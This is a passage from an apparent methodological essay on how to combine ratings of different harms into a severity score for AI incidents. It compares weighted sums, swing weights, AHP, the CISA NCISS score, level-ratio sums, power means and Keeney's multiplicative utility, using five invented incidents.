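Keeping the steps between levels equal, so that level 3 is worth 3/5, isolates the effect of the weights. The benefits case (C) then scores 0.54, the hospital deaths (A) 0.50, the lorry crash (D) 0.45, the home assistant (B) 0.40 and the pension loss (E) 0.25. The hospital deaths and the lorry crash now rank above the home assistant, whereas the equal-weight average ranked them below it. The benefits case is still first, and the pension loss is now last.

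The assessor should also check what trade-offs the points imply. If every dollar counts the same, these points make 200 deaths as bad as losing $80 billion, or $400 million per death. That is 40 times the $10 million per death in the Manifold question. At Manifold's price, 200 deaths would equal only $2 billion, and the financial swing would need 20 times the weight of the physical one. An assessor who finds both figures absurd can change the points, but redefining level 5 might be the better fix, because part of the problem is that the financial scale covers much worse disasters than the physical scale does.

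Suppose the designers extend the financial scale so that level 5 means a loss of $80 billion instead of $40 billion. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's rule is to multiply the old weight by the growth in the range of badness, here a factor of 2, and then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. The financial weight goes from 0.25 to 0.50 before rescaling, and the four weights become 0.40, 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08. The pension loss is now halfway up its scale and scores 0.20, against 0.40 for the hospital deaths, so it is still rated half as bad. If the designers keep the old weights, the pension loss scores 0.125 against 0.50 and is rated only a quarter as bad as the deaths, even though nobody has decided that money matters less.

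### People adjust their weights too little

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment when they set weights themselves. They asked 24 psychology students to weight six attributes of flats and six attributes of possible sites for a gas plant, and explicitly told them to consider the ranges. Four students couldn't follow the instructions, which left 20. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range on one attribute. For example, the largest number of break-ins near a flat was 20 a year in one version and 15 in the other. The students didn't adjust their weights appropriately.

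Since that change was fairly small, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt made it more obvious in the second experiment. They used cars with only two attributes, doubled the range of one, and asked participants directly whether the weights should change. Most thought the weights should stay the same. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to give it up when the list of options changes.

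Later experiments measured the shortfall and compared ways of asking. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and tested two methods. One asked people directly for the ratios between weights, and the other used regression to infer the weights. People adjusted too little under both, though the regression did better. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, according to a table in Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. (Monat's text puts the typical adjustment higher, at half of what theory requires.)

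*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods of setting weights in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance barely responded to an attribute's range, scoring 0.12 in Monat's summary on an index where 1 means full adjustment. Swing weights scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for a gain on another, scored 0.63 to 0.78, but they also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Swing weighting therefore adjusts for range far better than direct ratings do, but it still falls short of full adjustment by more than a third.

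Adjusting the weights too little can change a ranking. Monat constructs a case with three cars whose prices differ by only $200, for a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight. The method stretches those prices over the whole scale from 0 to 10. If the weights are not adjusted, the cheapest car beats the best one by 7.0 to 3.0, although it is worse in every respect except price. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9. With full adjustment, it loses by 1.8 to 8.2. Monat designed the case to produce the error, and notes that under-adjustment often makes no difference to the final choice.

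Monat's remedy is to fix each scale in advance, using the best and worst values in the assessor's experience, and then to use plain importance weights. An incident score already has fixed scales, since its level definitions don't change with each new batch of incidents. But relying on plain importance weights seems optimistic for AI harms. An assessor who gives financial harm 25% of the weight may be picturing an emptied bank account, while the scale runs to $40 billion.

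### Importance percentages and the analytic hierarchy process

When a committee sets weights directly by importance, such as 40% for safety and 20% for privacy, their actual effect depends on how the levels are defined. Somebody else may have written those definitions, perhaps after the weights were agreed. Direct weighting is still the obvious way to build a score, because the percentages look like a statement of the organisation's values.

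The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) replaces the percentages with comparisons of two attributes at a time. *Experimental study of the method for prioritizing IT incidents* (Gnatyuk, Sydorenko and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rank eight types of IT incident at broadcasting organisations. An expert states how many times more important each item is than every other item, and the answers fill a square table. The analyst divides each entry by its column total, then averages each row to get the weights. The final priorities are a weighted sum.

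Suppose an expert considers physical harm twice as important as financial harm, financial harm twice as important as loss of privacy, and physical harm four times as important as loss of privacy. The weights are then 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. These answers are perfectly consistent, since two times two is four. AHP measures inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which compares the contradictions in the expert's table of answers with those in random answers. Gnatyuk and colleagues accept a table if the ratio is below 0.1. This threshold is fairly lenient. If the expert had answered eight instead of four, the ratio would be about 0.05.

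The check catches careless answers, which a list of percentages would hide. But it can't detect that the questions left out the ranges. If the designers double the financial scale and the expert repeats the same three answers, the answers are still perfectly consistent but the financial weight is wrong. In principle the expert could compare swings ("how many times worse are 200 deaths than the loss of $40 billion?"), which would make AHP a form of swing weighting with a built-in check. Gnatyuk and colleagues have experts compare the "relative importance of threats" without stating ranges. Their method also gives priorities to types of incident, not single events, so a dead printer and a failed transmitter get the same priority because both are hardware incidents.

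### The NCCIC Cyber Incident Scoring System

The US government uses a weighted sum to score real incidents. Its cybersecurity operations centre, NCCIC, built the NCCIC Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which CISA now uses to rate the incidents that federal agencies report. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a guide covering the member states of a European security organisation, describes the formula as a weighted arithmetic mean. An analyst chooses a response in each of eight categories, and the responses' scores are weighted and combined into a total between 0 and 100.

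The total places an incident in one of seven bands, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define by their consequences. An Emergency is an imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives. Severe means a significant impact on public health, national security, the economy or civil liberties is likely, and High means a demonstrable impact is likely. The remaining bands, in descending order, are Medium, Low, Baseline–Minor and Baseline–Negligible.

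NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its settings are "notional" and differ from those NCCIC used, so any worked example has to assume the weights. The example below weights all eight categories equally and spaces CISA's published response options evenly from 0 to 100. The scores in the last four rows are also assumed. The first incident is A, in which wrong pump settings killed 200 patients, assuming CISA accepted it as a cyber incident. In the second, a foreign intelligence service steals administrator passwords from the same hospital network but disrupts nothing.

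| Category | What it covers | Pump settings | Stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Disruption of services | 100 | 0 |
| Information impact | Data lost, stolen or corrupted | 0 | 86 |
| Recoverability | Time and resources needed to recover | 0 | 67 |
| Location of observed activity | How close to critical and safety systems | 100 | 33 |
| Observed activity | What the attacker was doing | 0 | 50 |
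| Actor characterisation | Type of attacker | 0 | 100 |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors rely on the victim | 50 | 50 |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim's service stopped completely | 50 | 50 |
| **Score** | | **37.5** | **54.5** |

The theft scores well above the fatal pump failure. None of the eight categories counts deaths or injuries, even though the definition of an Emergency refers to American lives. The pump failure also earns no points for an attacker, since there was none, or for difficulty of repair, since it was quick to fix. It would score higher than the theft if functional impact had more than about 2.4 times the weight of each other category, which may well be true of NCCIC's real weights. The lower score for the pumps may even be reasonable for the system's purpose of directing cybersecurity staff, who can do something about an intruder,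 but it would be a poor measure of harm.

NCISS also does badly on the independence conditions. A hospital's potential impact on the country should matter more when its services are down than when they are running normally. Difference independence therefore fails, because the size of a step in one category depends on the level of another. CISA calls cross-sector dependency a "weighting factor", which suggests multiplying by it, but the formula adds it. An event that had no effect at this hospital would therefore still score 12.5 points in the worked case. CVSS avoids this problem with its rule that a flaw with no impact scores zero.

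Several NCISS categories concern what might happen next, and CISA describes the result as a risk rating, so the relevant test is additive independence. That condition looks no more likely to hold. Officials would presumably worry much more about a capable attacker inside a vital organisation than about two separate incidents, one involving a capable attacker and the other a vital organisation.

The weights have the range problem as well. NCCIC recommends that organisations tailor the options and values to their own needs, and as the security firm LIFARS (2018) points out, they will disagree about which categories matter most. In *CISA National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS)*, a manual for a commercial product that includes the score, Noor explains that each category has a weight "to signify its importance". Users of that product can add their own options and values, but if they add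 a worse option at the top of a category, the range grows and the old weight no longer fits. A wrong weight can also have consequences outside the organisation, at least in CISA's own version of the score, because CISA suggests that agencies treat an incident rated High as a major incident, which they have to report to Congress within seven days.

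## Whether a weighted sum keeps extreme incidents at the top

The swing weights lifted the hospital deaths (A) above the home assistant (B), but they left the benefits case (C) in first place and dropped the pension loss (E) to last. As long as the levels enter the sum as 0 to 5, no set of weights can rank both catastrophes, A and E, above C. For A to outrank C, the weight on physical harm must be more than 1.5 times the combined weight of financial harm and rights. For E to outrank C, the weight on financial harm must be more than 1.5 times the combined weight of physical harm and rights. These conditions can't both hold, because the weights on physical and financial harm would each have to be larger than the other.

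### No weights protect every kind of catastrophe

The same problem arises with any number of attributes. Take n attributes whose weights add up to 1, and call the top level M. An incident at level m on every attribute scores exactly m whatever the weights are, because the average of identical numbers is that number. A catastrophe of one kind, at level M on one attribute and 0 on the rest, scores M times the weight of that attribute. To rank every such catastrophe above the incident at level m, the weights must satisfy n conditions:

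w₁ × M > m, w₂ × M > m, ..., wₙ × M > m

Now add the conditions together. The weights sum to 1, so the left-hand sides total M and the right-hand sides total n × m:

M > n × m

If this inequality fails, no set of weights can keep every catastrophe at the top. If it holds, equal weights will, because each catastrophe then scores M/n, which is more than m.

With four attributes and a top level of 5, the inequality narrowly holds for m = 1, since 5 is more than 4. Every weight has to exceed 0.2, so none can reach 0.4. The swing weights don't meet this condition, because psychological harm has a weight of only 0.10. Lasting mental illness in 10,000 people therefore scores 0.5, while an incident at level 1 on all four attributes scores 1. At m = 2 the inequality fails, since 5 is less than 8. With thirteen attributes, the number of categories in MIT's taxonomy, it fails even at m = 1.

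Designers can still choose weights that rank some catastrophes higher, but this lowers the rank of others. A catastrophe in one attribute outranks an incident at level m in every attribute only if that attribute's weight is above m/M, and fewer than M/m attributes can have such a weight at once. At m = 2, at most two of the four harms can. With thirteen categories, at most four can have enough weight for a catastrophe to outrank an incident at level 1 in every category. Catastrophes in the remaining categories, of which there are at least nine, score no higher than that incident.

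### What the levels are worth

The proof treats the level numbers as amounts, which would be harder to do by accident if the levels were letters. The risk assessment guide from RIVM (2022), the Dutch public health institute, sorts each type of impact into five classes from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and adding a C to a D requires first assigning a number to each.

Once a value function v supplies those amounts, the inequality becomes v(M) > n × v(m). With equal weights, every catastrophe then ranks above an incident at level 2 on all four attributes if a level 5 is more than four times as bad as a level 2. Presumably everyone thinks 200 deaths are more than four times as bad as some minor burns, so a sum of realistic amounts ranks A and B correctly.

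The simplest such value function assumes that each level is r times as bad as the one below it, where r is the level ratio. A harm at level 3 then counts as r³ and a harm at level 5 as r⁵. Level 0 has to count as zero, because r⁰ is 1 and every harm that didn't happen would otherwise add a point. With equal weights, the five incidents come out like this:

| Incident | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
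|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hospital deaths) and E (pension loss) | 7.6 | 32 | 243 | 100,000 |
| D (lorry crash) | 6.6 | 18 | 84 | 10,010 |
| C (benefits stopped) | 10.1 | 24 | 81 | 3,000 |
| B (home assistant) | 9.0 | 16 | 36 | 400 |

Every column still uses a plain sum. A overtakes B when r⁵ exceeds 4r², which happens when the ratio r is above about 1.59, and A overtakes C above about 1.73. D overtakes B above about 1.86 and C above about 2.88. The order of all five cases is the same for any larger ratio, so an assessor who is unsure whether to use 5 or 50 can rank them without deciding.

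Ordinary 0-to-5 scoring also implies ratios between adjacent levels, and these shrink towards the top. A 2 counts as twice a 1, but a 5 counts as only 1.25 times a 4. The ratios are therefore smallest where the scores need to reflect the difference between three deaths and 200.

Sums in the tens of thousands are awkward to publish, so a scheme with r = 10 might report the base-10 logarithm instead. A and E then score 5.0, D just over 4.0, C 3.48 and B 2.60. These scores always satisfy

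worst level ≤ log₁₀(sum) ≤ worst level + log₁₀(n)

because the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. With four attributes, harm of several kinds can add at most 0.60 to the worst level. B gets the full 0.60, since all four of its ratings are equal.

With thirteen attributes the allowance grows to 1.11, which is more than a whole level. An incident at level 4 on all thirteen would score 5.11 and outrank an incident with a single level 5. If r is larger than the number of attributes, a single harm at one level outranks any combination of harms at lower levels. The sum then sorts incidents by their worst rating, as the maximum rule does, but it also ranks an incident with two level 5 ratings above an incident with one.

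Unequal weights matter much less once the levels have realistic sizes. With r = 10, the swing weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 give scores of 50,000 for A, 25,000 for E, about 5,000 for D, 900 for C and 100 for B. The order is the same as with equal weights, except that A and E no longer tie.

### Estimating the level ratio

An assessor can find r by picking one kind of harm and asking how many separate incidents at level 3 would together be as bad as one at level 4. The answer is the ratio for that step. The assessor then repeats the question for the other steps and checks the answers against a longer jump. Someone who answers 4 for the step from level 2 to 3 and 5 for the step from level 3 to 4 should also say that about 20 incidents at level 2 are as bad as one at level 4. If the ratios differ a lot, each step can keep its own. For example, ratios of 3, 5, 10 and 20 give the five levels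 values of 1, 3, 15, 150 and 3,000.

The other way is to calculate the ratio from the level definitions, if they contain amounts. Suppose level 1 of the financial scale means a loss of $40,000 and level 5 means $40 billion. Level 5 is then a million times level 1, so with four equal steps between them, each level is about 32 times the one below. In the physical column, D has three deaths at level 4 and A has 200 at level 5, a ratio of about 67. This method doesn't work at lower levels, because minor burns are not a fraction of a death in any obvious sense, so the assessor has to go back to asking about trade-offs.

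Setting r from the thresholds also assumes that each additional death or dollar lost is equally bad. An assessor who thinks a tenfold loss is only five times as bad should set r to 5 for a tenfold step.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) converts different kinds of damage into money and adds up the amounts. Its method report, FOCP (2020), sets out the scales for the damage indicators. The results appear in *Risk matrix and hazard files*, which places scenarios by their estimated total damage in billions of Swiss francs. The office sets these prices by judgement and revises them. The 2020 version changed some of the marginal costs and scaling factors, and the latest version modified four of the damage indicators, including casualties (FOCP, 2025).

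### The case for plain linear scores

An assessor could instead just add up the 0-to-5 scores. There is a serious case for this, because crude sums have worked surprisingly well in the past.

The classic statement is by Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. "Improper" means that nobody has chosen the weights to fit the data. They might all be equal, or come from intuition, or even be random. Dawes reports five comparisons that he had made with Bernard Corrigan in 1974, between sums of this kind and human judges who saw the same information. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets per study and fixed only the direction in which each variable counted. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, so 1 would be perfect:

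| What the judges and sums predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
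| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and they beat regression weights in three of the four studies that tested those weights on new cases. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights. For thirteen kinds of harm, that would be roughly 200 to 260 incidents whose true severity is known, and nobody could compile them until someone had settled what true severity is.

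The ellipses are the most interesting case for a severity score because they show that a sum can approximate a non-additive rule well. Each ellipse's true value came from multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so no feature counted on its own. A plain sum still correlated at 0.97 with that value.

Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables but bad at combining them, and he and Corrigan think it is enough to choose the right variables and add them up. Dawes cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did. This is a good reason not to replace a formula with an assessor's general impression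 of how bad an incident was.

There is also a mathematical reason why the weights matter so little. If two variables are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first double and a sum that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the worst case in 1975, which McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, restates. If all pairs of k attributes have the same correlation ρ, then the squared correlation between an equally weighted sum and one with the true weights is at least

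(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

If four harms correlate at 0.5, the two sums have a correlation of at least 0.79, even when three of the true weights are zero.

Simulations of decision-making support the same conclusion. Durbach's 2003 thesis, *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, simulated a decision maker choosing among 15 options on seven criteria, with preferences that followed a multiplicative formula. An additive model ranked the truly best option first in 75% of runs and in the top two in 90%. Errors in the weights did little damage unless they were fairly severe, but leaving out a criterion was worse. In a further experiment with several flaws in the model, omitting one criterion moved the best option's average rank from 2.2 to 3.7.

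### Why the record doesn't cover the scale

Most of this evidence concerns weights. Studies in the same literature suggest that the spacing of the levels needs much more care. Stewart (1993), in *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support*, concluded from simulations that a model needs to include the curves in people's value functions. Stewart (1996) found that additive models identify the right order well if departures from the ideal are moderate and the analyst puts enough effort into modelling how the value of a further step changes along the scale.

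In Durbach's experiment, replacing each curve with one straight line instead of four shorter ones only moved the best option from an average position of 3.4 to 3.7, but those curves were nearly straight to begin with. Durbach notes that Stewart got extremely poor results with a single line, and expects the same for curves that bend consistently in one direction. A severity scale with a level ratio of 10 bends about as sharply as any scale in use. If all six levels are equally common, the ratings 0 to 5 correlate with the amounts of harm at 0.92 when the level ratio is 2, but at only 0.71 when it is 10.

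Dawes describes a case in which rescaling the inputs reversed the result. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt from five financial ratios, and found that 77% of the officers did better than linear models of their own judgements. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, so he rescaled them and ran the comparison again. This time, 72% of the models beat the officers. Goldberg's rescaling pulled extreme values in, whereas a severity score usually has to stretch them out, so the case doesn't favour any particular curve. But it shows that results can depend heavily on rescaling, a step that most users of a score never see.

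University rankings have the same weakness. Stewart (2014), in *Value measurement theory and league tables*, complains that people argue about the weights but hardly anyone notices how the compilers scaled each criterion, even though the scaling can change the rankings more. A linear scale gives the same credit for going from 100 publications a year to 150 as for going from 1,000 to 1,050, though the two increases are not generally worth the same.

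### Rare extremes and harms that don't rise together

A score can have a very high rank correlation with the true severity order and still misplace the worst incident. Suppose a score puts 1,000 incidents in the correct order, except that it ranks the worst one 500th. The correlation is still 0.9985. If it ranks the worst incident last, the correlation is 0.994.

Critics objected to Dawes's use of correlations because some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best few from a list, and that correlation suits this because it reflects ranks well. His argument seems fair for graduate admissions, where a department that misses its best applicant gets a slightly weaker one. It is much less convincing when the missed case is a hospital network with 200 deaths. None of Dawes's five comparisons had an outcome that extreme, since grades, diagnoses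 and ratings all have a limited range.

The other gap is that equal weights do well only if the attributes tend to rise together, or are at least not negatively correlated. McClelland argues that in real choices they usually are negatively correlated. Any positive weights will select an option that is better in every respect, so the weights only matter among options that are better in some ways and worse in others. Among those, the attributes correlate negatively almost by definition.

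The same argument applies to incidents. Any sensible rule will rank an incident that is worse in every respect first, so the hard comparisons are those like A against B. Across the five example incidents, the physical and financial ratings correlate at −0.93. McClelland works through a case with the same correlation. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variation in the true scores, and ignoring the less important attribute would be better. The five incidents are invented and deliberately difficult. Harms in a real database may well rise together, because a bad failure tends to do several kinds of damage. Anyone with a few hundred rated incidents can check whether they do.

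Dawes and McClelland disagree about the same example, Denver's choice of a new police bullet in the 1970s. The police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, weighted them equally and found a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury. The city council accepted it. Dawes rightly counts this as a success for simple addition, since it settled a bitter argument. But McClelland calculates that if stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the equal-weight choice provided only 65% of the best bullet's value.

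McClelland proposes ranking the attributes by importance and setting the weights from the ranks. In a test with 24 cars and 11 attributes, the top car under equal weights was worth 13% less than the best one, while rank weights put the best car first. For the four harms, rank weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With levels from 0 to 5, the benefits case then scores highest at 2.7, and the 200 hospital deaths tie with the home assistant at 2.0. The inequality applies to rank weights as it does to any others. Correcting the scale first works better, since even equal weights then put both catastrophes at the top.

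### When several moderate harms are worse

A large level ratio can rank an extreme incident above one that did more harm in total. Suppose level 4 covers damage from $100 million up to $1 billion, and level 5 starts there. One AI failure costs investors $1 billion. Another costs investors, homeowners and a city's water system $900 million each, which an assessor rates under three separate attributes. With r = 10, the first scores 100,000 and the second 30,000, although the second did 2.7 times as much damage. This happens because a $900 million loss gets the same score as a $100 million loss, while a $1 billion loss gets ten times that score. Where the harm is measured in dollars or deaths, it is better to add the amounts themselves, as the Swiss office does with francs, and to keep levels for harms that can't be counted.

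The comparison between C and D is harder. A reasonable person could think that wrongly stopping several thousand people's benefits was worse than killing three road workers, especially if the same people suffered all three of C's harms. In that case, the independence conditions fail and a sum probably understates the total. C ranks above D only if the level ratio is below 2.88. The trade-off questions are a better guide to the ratio than the order designers want for a prominent case like this, because the same ratio will decide every other comparison. An assessor who says that three harms at level 3 equal one at level 4 has already accepted that four harms at level 3 are worse than one at level 4.

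This only holds if the moderate harms are distinct. A scheme with separate columns for economic, reputational and psychological harm could count one stolen deposit three times, for the money, the damage to the victim's credit record and the distress. Splitting a column in two has a similar effect, because it raises the score of every incident involving that kind of harm, even though no one was hurt more. Before letting several moderate ratings outrank a severe one, an assessor should therefore be able to identify a loss under each that isn't already counted in the others.

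## Non-linear rules and how they rank the same incidents

Level ratios fix a weighted sum by changing the numbers that go into it. Designers can instead keep the levels at 0 to 5 and change the rule that combines them. Many such rules exist, but most come from fields that combine good things, such as a country's health and income, and some do the opposite of what a severity score needs.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, sort rules into three classes of compensation. Under a fully compensatory rule, such as a weighted sum, one rating offsets another at a fixed rate. Under a partially compensatory rule the rate depends on the levels. Under a non-compensatory rule, one rating sets a limit that the others can't shift. The class depends on the scale as well as the formula. The level-ratio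 sum is fully compensatory in amounts of harm, but someone who saw only the levels would say it allows almost no compensation.

The review also compares 17 methods on invented data for ten countries. Most of the rankings were similar, differing mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles and for methods that take their weights from the data. Incidents A, D and E are about as unbalanced as ratings can get, so their ranking depends heavily on the choice of rule.

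### The maximum and worst-first comparison

The simplest alternative to a sum is the maximum rule:

score = highest rating

A and E score 5, D scores 4, C scores 3 and B scores 2. Anyone who uses this rule judges an incident to be only as bad as its worst harm.

The maximum rule has no weights, so only the level definitions make different kinds of harm comparable. A level 5 must be equally bad in every column. The assessor in the swing-weighting example thought that losing $40 billion was half as bad as 200 deaths, so they would have to raise the top financial level to $80 billion before using the maximum.

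The rule also gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) the same score, so 200 deaths rank equal to 200 deaths plus a $40 billion loss, a whole country's medical records exposed online and lasting mental illness in 10,000 people.

Worst-first lexicographic comparison fixes this. The assessor sorts each incident's ratings from highest to lowest, then compares the worst ratings first, the second worst if those tie, and so on. With four attributes, the assessor can write the sorted ratings as a four-digit number. A and E become 5000, D 4100, C 3330 and B 2222, while the incident with four catastrophes becomes 5555. These numbers only give an order, so adding them up over a month would be a mistake.

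A level-ratio sum with a large enough ratio gives the same order by plain addition. It also has the same weakness, because it ranks an incident with a single attribute at level 5 above one with every attribute at level 4.

### Powers and means

A less drastic option is to square the ratings before adding them:

score = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²

Under squaring, C scores 27, A and E 25, D 17 and B 16. Squaring treats each further step on a harm as worse than the last, so going from 4 to 5 adds nine points and going from 0 to 1 adds one. This lifts both catastrophes above the home assistant but not above the benefits case, which takes a higher exponent. A overtakes C at an exponent of about 2.15, and D overtakes C at about 3.8. With fourth powers, A and E score 625, D 257, C 243 and B 64.

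The power mean puts these sums back on the original scale. With n equally weighted attributes and exponent p, it is

score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + ... + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

A power mean with exponent p = 1 is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the incident's highest level. Taking the root doesn't change the order of incidents, so a power mean ranks them exactly as the sum of level^p does. It therefore needs the same independence conditions as any other sum, and it can't represent harms that make each other worse.

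It also spaces the levels oddly. To make a level 5 ten times as bad as a level 4, the exponent has to be about 10.3, which makes a level 2 nearly 1,300 times as bad as a level 1. Even ranking an incident with one level 5 above an incident with level 4 on all four attributes requires an exponent above 6.2. A level ratio sets the spacing more directly, and an assessor can estimate it by asking about trade-offs.

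Exponents below 1 have the opposite effect and are popular for combining good things. As the exponent approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the ratings. The UN's Human Development Index uses the geometric mean so that good schools can't fully make up for poor health. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the same idea to ten abilities of AI models. GPT-4's score falls from 27% with the ordinary average to 0 with the geometric mean, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 16%, because each model had at least one ability rated at zero. This penalty seems reasonable for abilities, since a system that can't store memories will struggle with many other tasks.

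The geometric mean works very badly for harms, because zero is the best possible rating and a single zero makes the whole score zero. It gives B a score of 2 and every other incident a score of 0. The incident with 200 deaths scores 0 because nobody lost money. Adding 1 to every rating to get rid of the zeros doesn't help much. B then scores 3.0, C 2.8, D 1.8, and A and E 1.6, so the catastrophes come last. A designer who borrows a rule that "penalises imbalance" should check whether high ratings on the scale are good or bad.

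### The complement product and Keeney's interaction constant

One way to turn the geometric mean's product round is to multiply what each harm leaves intact, which gives the complement product that CVSS uses for impact. With a, b, c and d as the four levels divided by 5, the rule is

score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

A and E score 1, C 0.936, B 0.870 and D 0.840. The rule treats each harm as destroying a share of whatever the others left undamaged. A level 5 leaves nothing, so no combination of lesser harms can outrank it, but lesser harms can outrank a level 4. The physical rating for D's three road deaths leaves 0.2 undamaged by itself, while B's four level 2 ratings leave only 0.6⁴, or 0.13, so the lorry crash ranks below the minor burns and repair bills. With thirteen categories of harm, an incident at level 1 in every category would score 0.945, well above the 0.8 for a single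 level 4. Like the maximum, the rule also can't separate incidents that have a level 5 rating, because they all score 1.

The complement product is a special case of a formula from decision analysis. Keeney (1968), in *Quasi‐separable utility functions*, showed that under certain assumptions a utility function for two attributes has the form

U = Uₓ + Uᵧ + K × Uₓ × Uᵧ

where K is an interaction constant that the analyst has to find by asking. If K is −1, this is the complement product for two harms. The version for any number of attributes, as Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida, in *Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions*, write it, is

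1 + K × U = (1 + K × k₁ × u₁) × (1 + K × k₂ × u₂) × ... × (1 + K × kₙ × uₙ)

Applied to harm, each u is the badness of one harm from 0 to 1. Each k is the badness of that harm at its worst level with no other harm present, on a scale where all the harms at their worst together count as 1. The k's determine K through the equation

1 + K = (1 + K × k₁) × (1 + K × k₂) × ... × (1 + K × kₙ)

If the k's add up to 1, the formula reduces to a weighted sum and K is 0. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative, and each harm adds less when others are already present. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and each harm adds more when others are already present.

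Setting every k to 1 makes K equal to −1 and produces the complement product. Using that rule means judging 200 deaths alone to be as bad as all four catastrophes at once. Few people would agree with that judgment, and the ranking depends heavily on it. If one catastrophe is only half as bad as all four, every k is 0.5 and K is about −0.91. With evenly spaced levels, C then scores 0.68, B 0.61, A and E 0.50, and D 0.46. For A to outrank C, each k must be above about 0.90. A positive K lowers the scores of single-catastrophe incidents even further relative to B and C. With every k at 0.1, for example, K is about 6.6, and A scores 0.10, compared with 0.24 for B and 0.26 for C.

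Multiplication alone therefore does little to keep extreme harms ranked high. Stretching the levels works better here too, and the formula allows it because it accepts any value function for the u's.

### Finding K by asking

The analyst asks the assessor two kinds of question, adapted to harms from those Nishizaki and colleagues describe for choices between good outcomes. The assessor first compares an incident that is certain to kill 200 people and do no other harm with a gamble that causes all four catastrophes with probability p and no harm otherwise. The p that makes the two equally bad is the k for physical harm. The assessor then says what level of physical harm alone would be as bad as losing $40 billion alone. If that level has a badness of 0.6, the financial k is 0.6 times the physical k. Once the assessor has answered the same question for the other harms, the analyst can calculate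 K from the equation. For a completed incident, the assessor can skip the gamble and judge directly what fraction of the combined badness the deaths account for.

The analyst should first check that the formula applies. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, give a convenient test for three or more attributes. The utility function is either additive or multiplicative if two things are true of one chosen attribute: its trade-offs with each of the others do not depend on the remaining attributes, and preferences between gambles on it do not depend on any of the others. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* notes that the number of conditions equals the number of attributes, so thirteen harms need thirteen checks. The same paper applied the method to the development of Mexico City's airport facilities,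 where the six attributes included cost, casualties per accident and the number of people displaced.

The questions are hard to answer, though. Keeney and Sicherman complain that they involve extreme levels, and that the gamble makes people think about every attribute changing at once. Their program could avoid the gamble by calculating K from pairs of outcomes the user considered equally good. This would help with incidents, since nobody has much experience of comparing 200 deaths with four simultaneous catastrophes.

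All the harms also share one K. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains that, for goods, a positive K makes every pair of attributes complements and a negative K makes every pair substitutes. An incident score may need both. Losing benefits and losing the right to a hearing probably make each other worse, while economic and reputational harm may partly count the same loss twice. Keeney and Sicherman address this by nesting one formula inside another, which gives a group of related attributes its own constant.

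### Anchoring the score on the worst harm

Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* describes a rule for scoring AI security incidents in which each kind of harm has a weight. The base score is the largest weight among the harms present. The rule then adds half the summed weight of the other harms, up to a fixed cap. The cap is meant to stop many minor harms from equalling one severe harm. Singh published the method as a technical disclosure to prevent anyone from patenting it.

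The original rule adds up weights for the harms that are present, so applying it to the five incidents requires an adaptation. Using levels in place of weights, and a cap of 1, it becomes

score = highest rating + the smaller of 1 and half the sum of the other ratings

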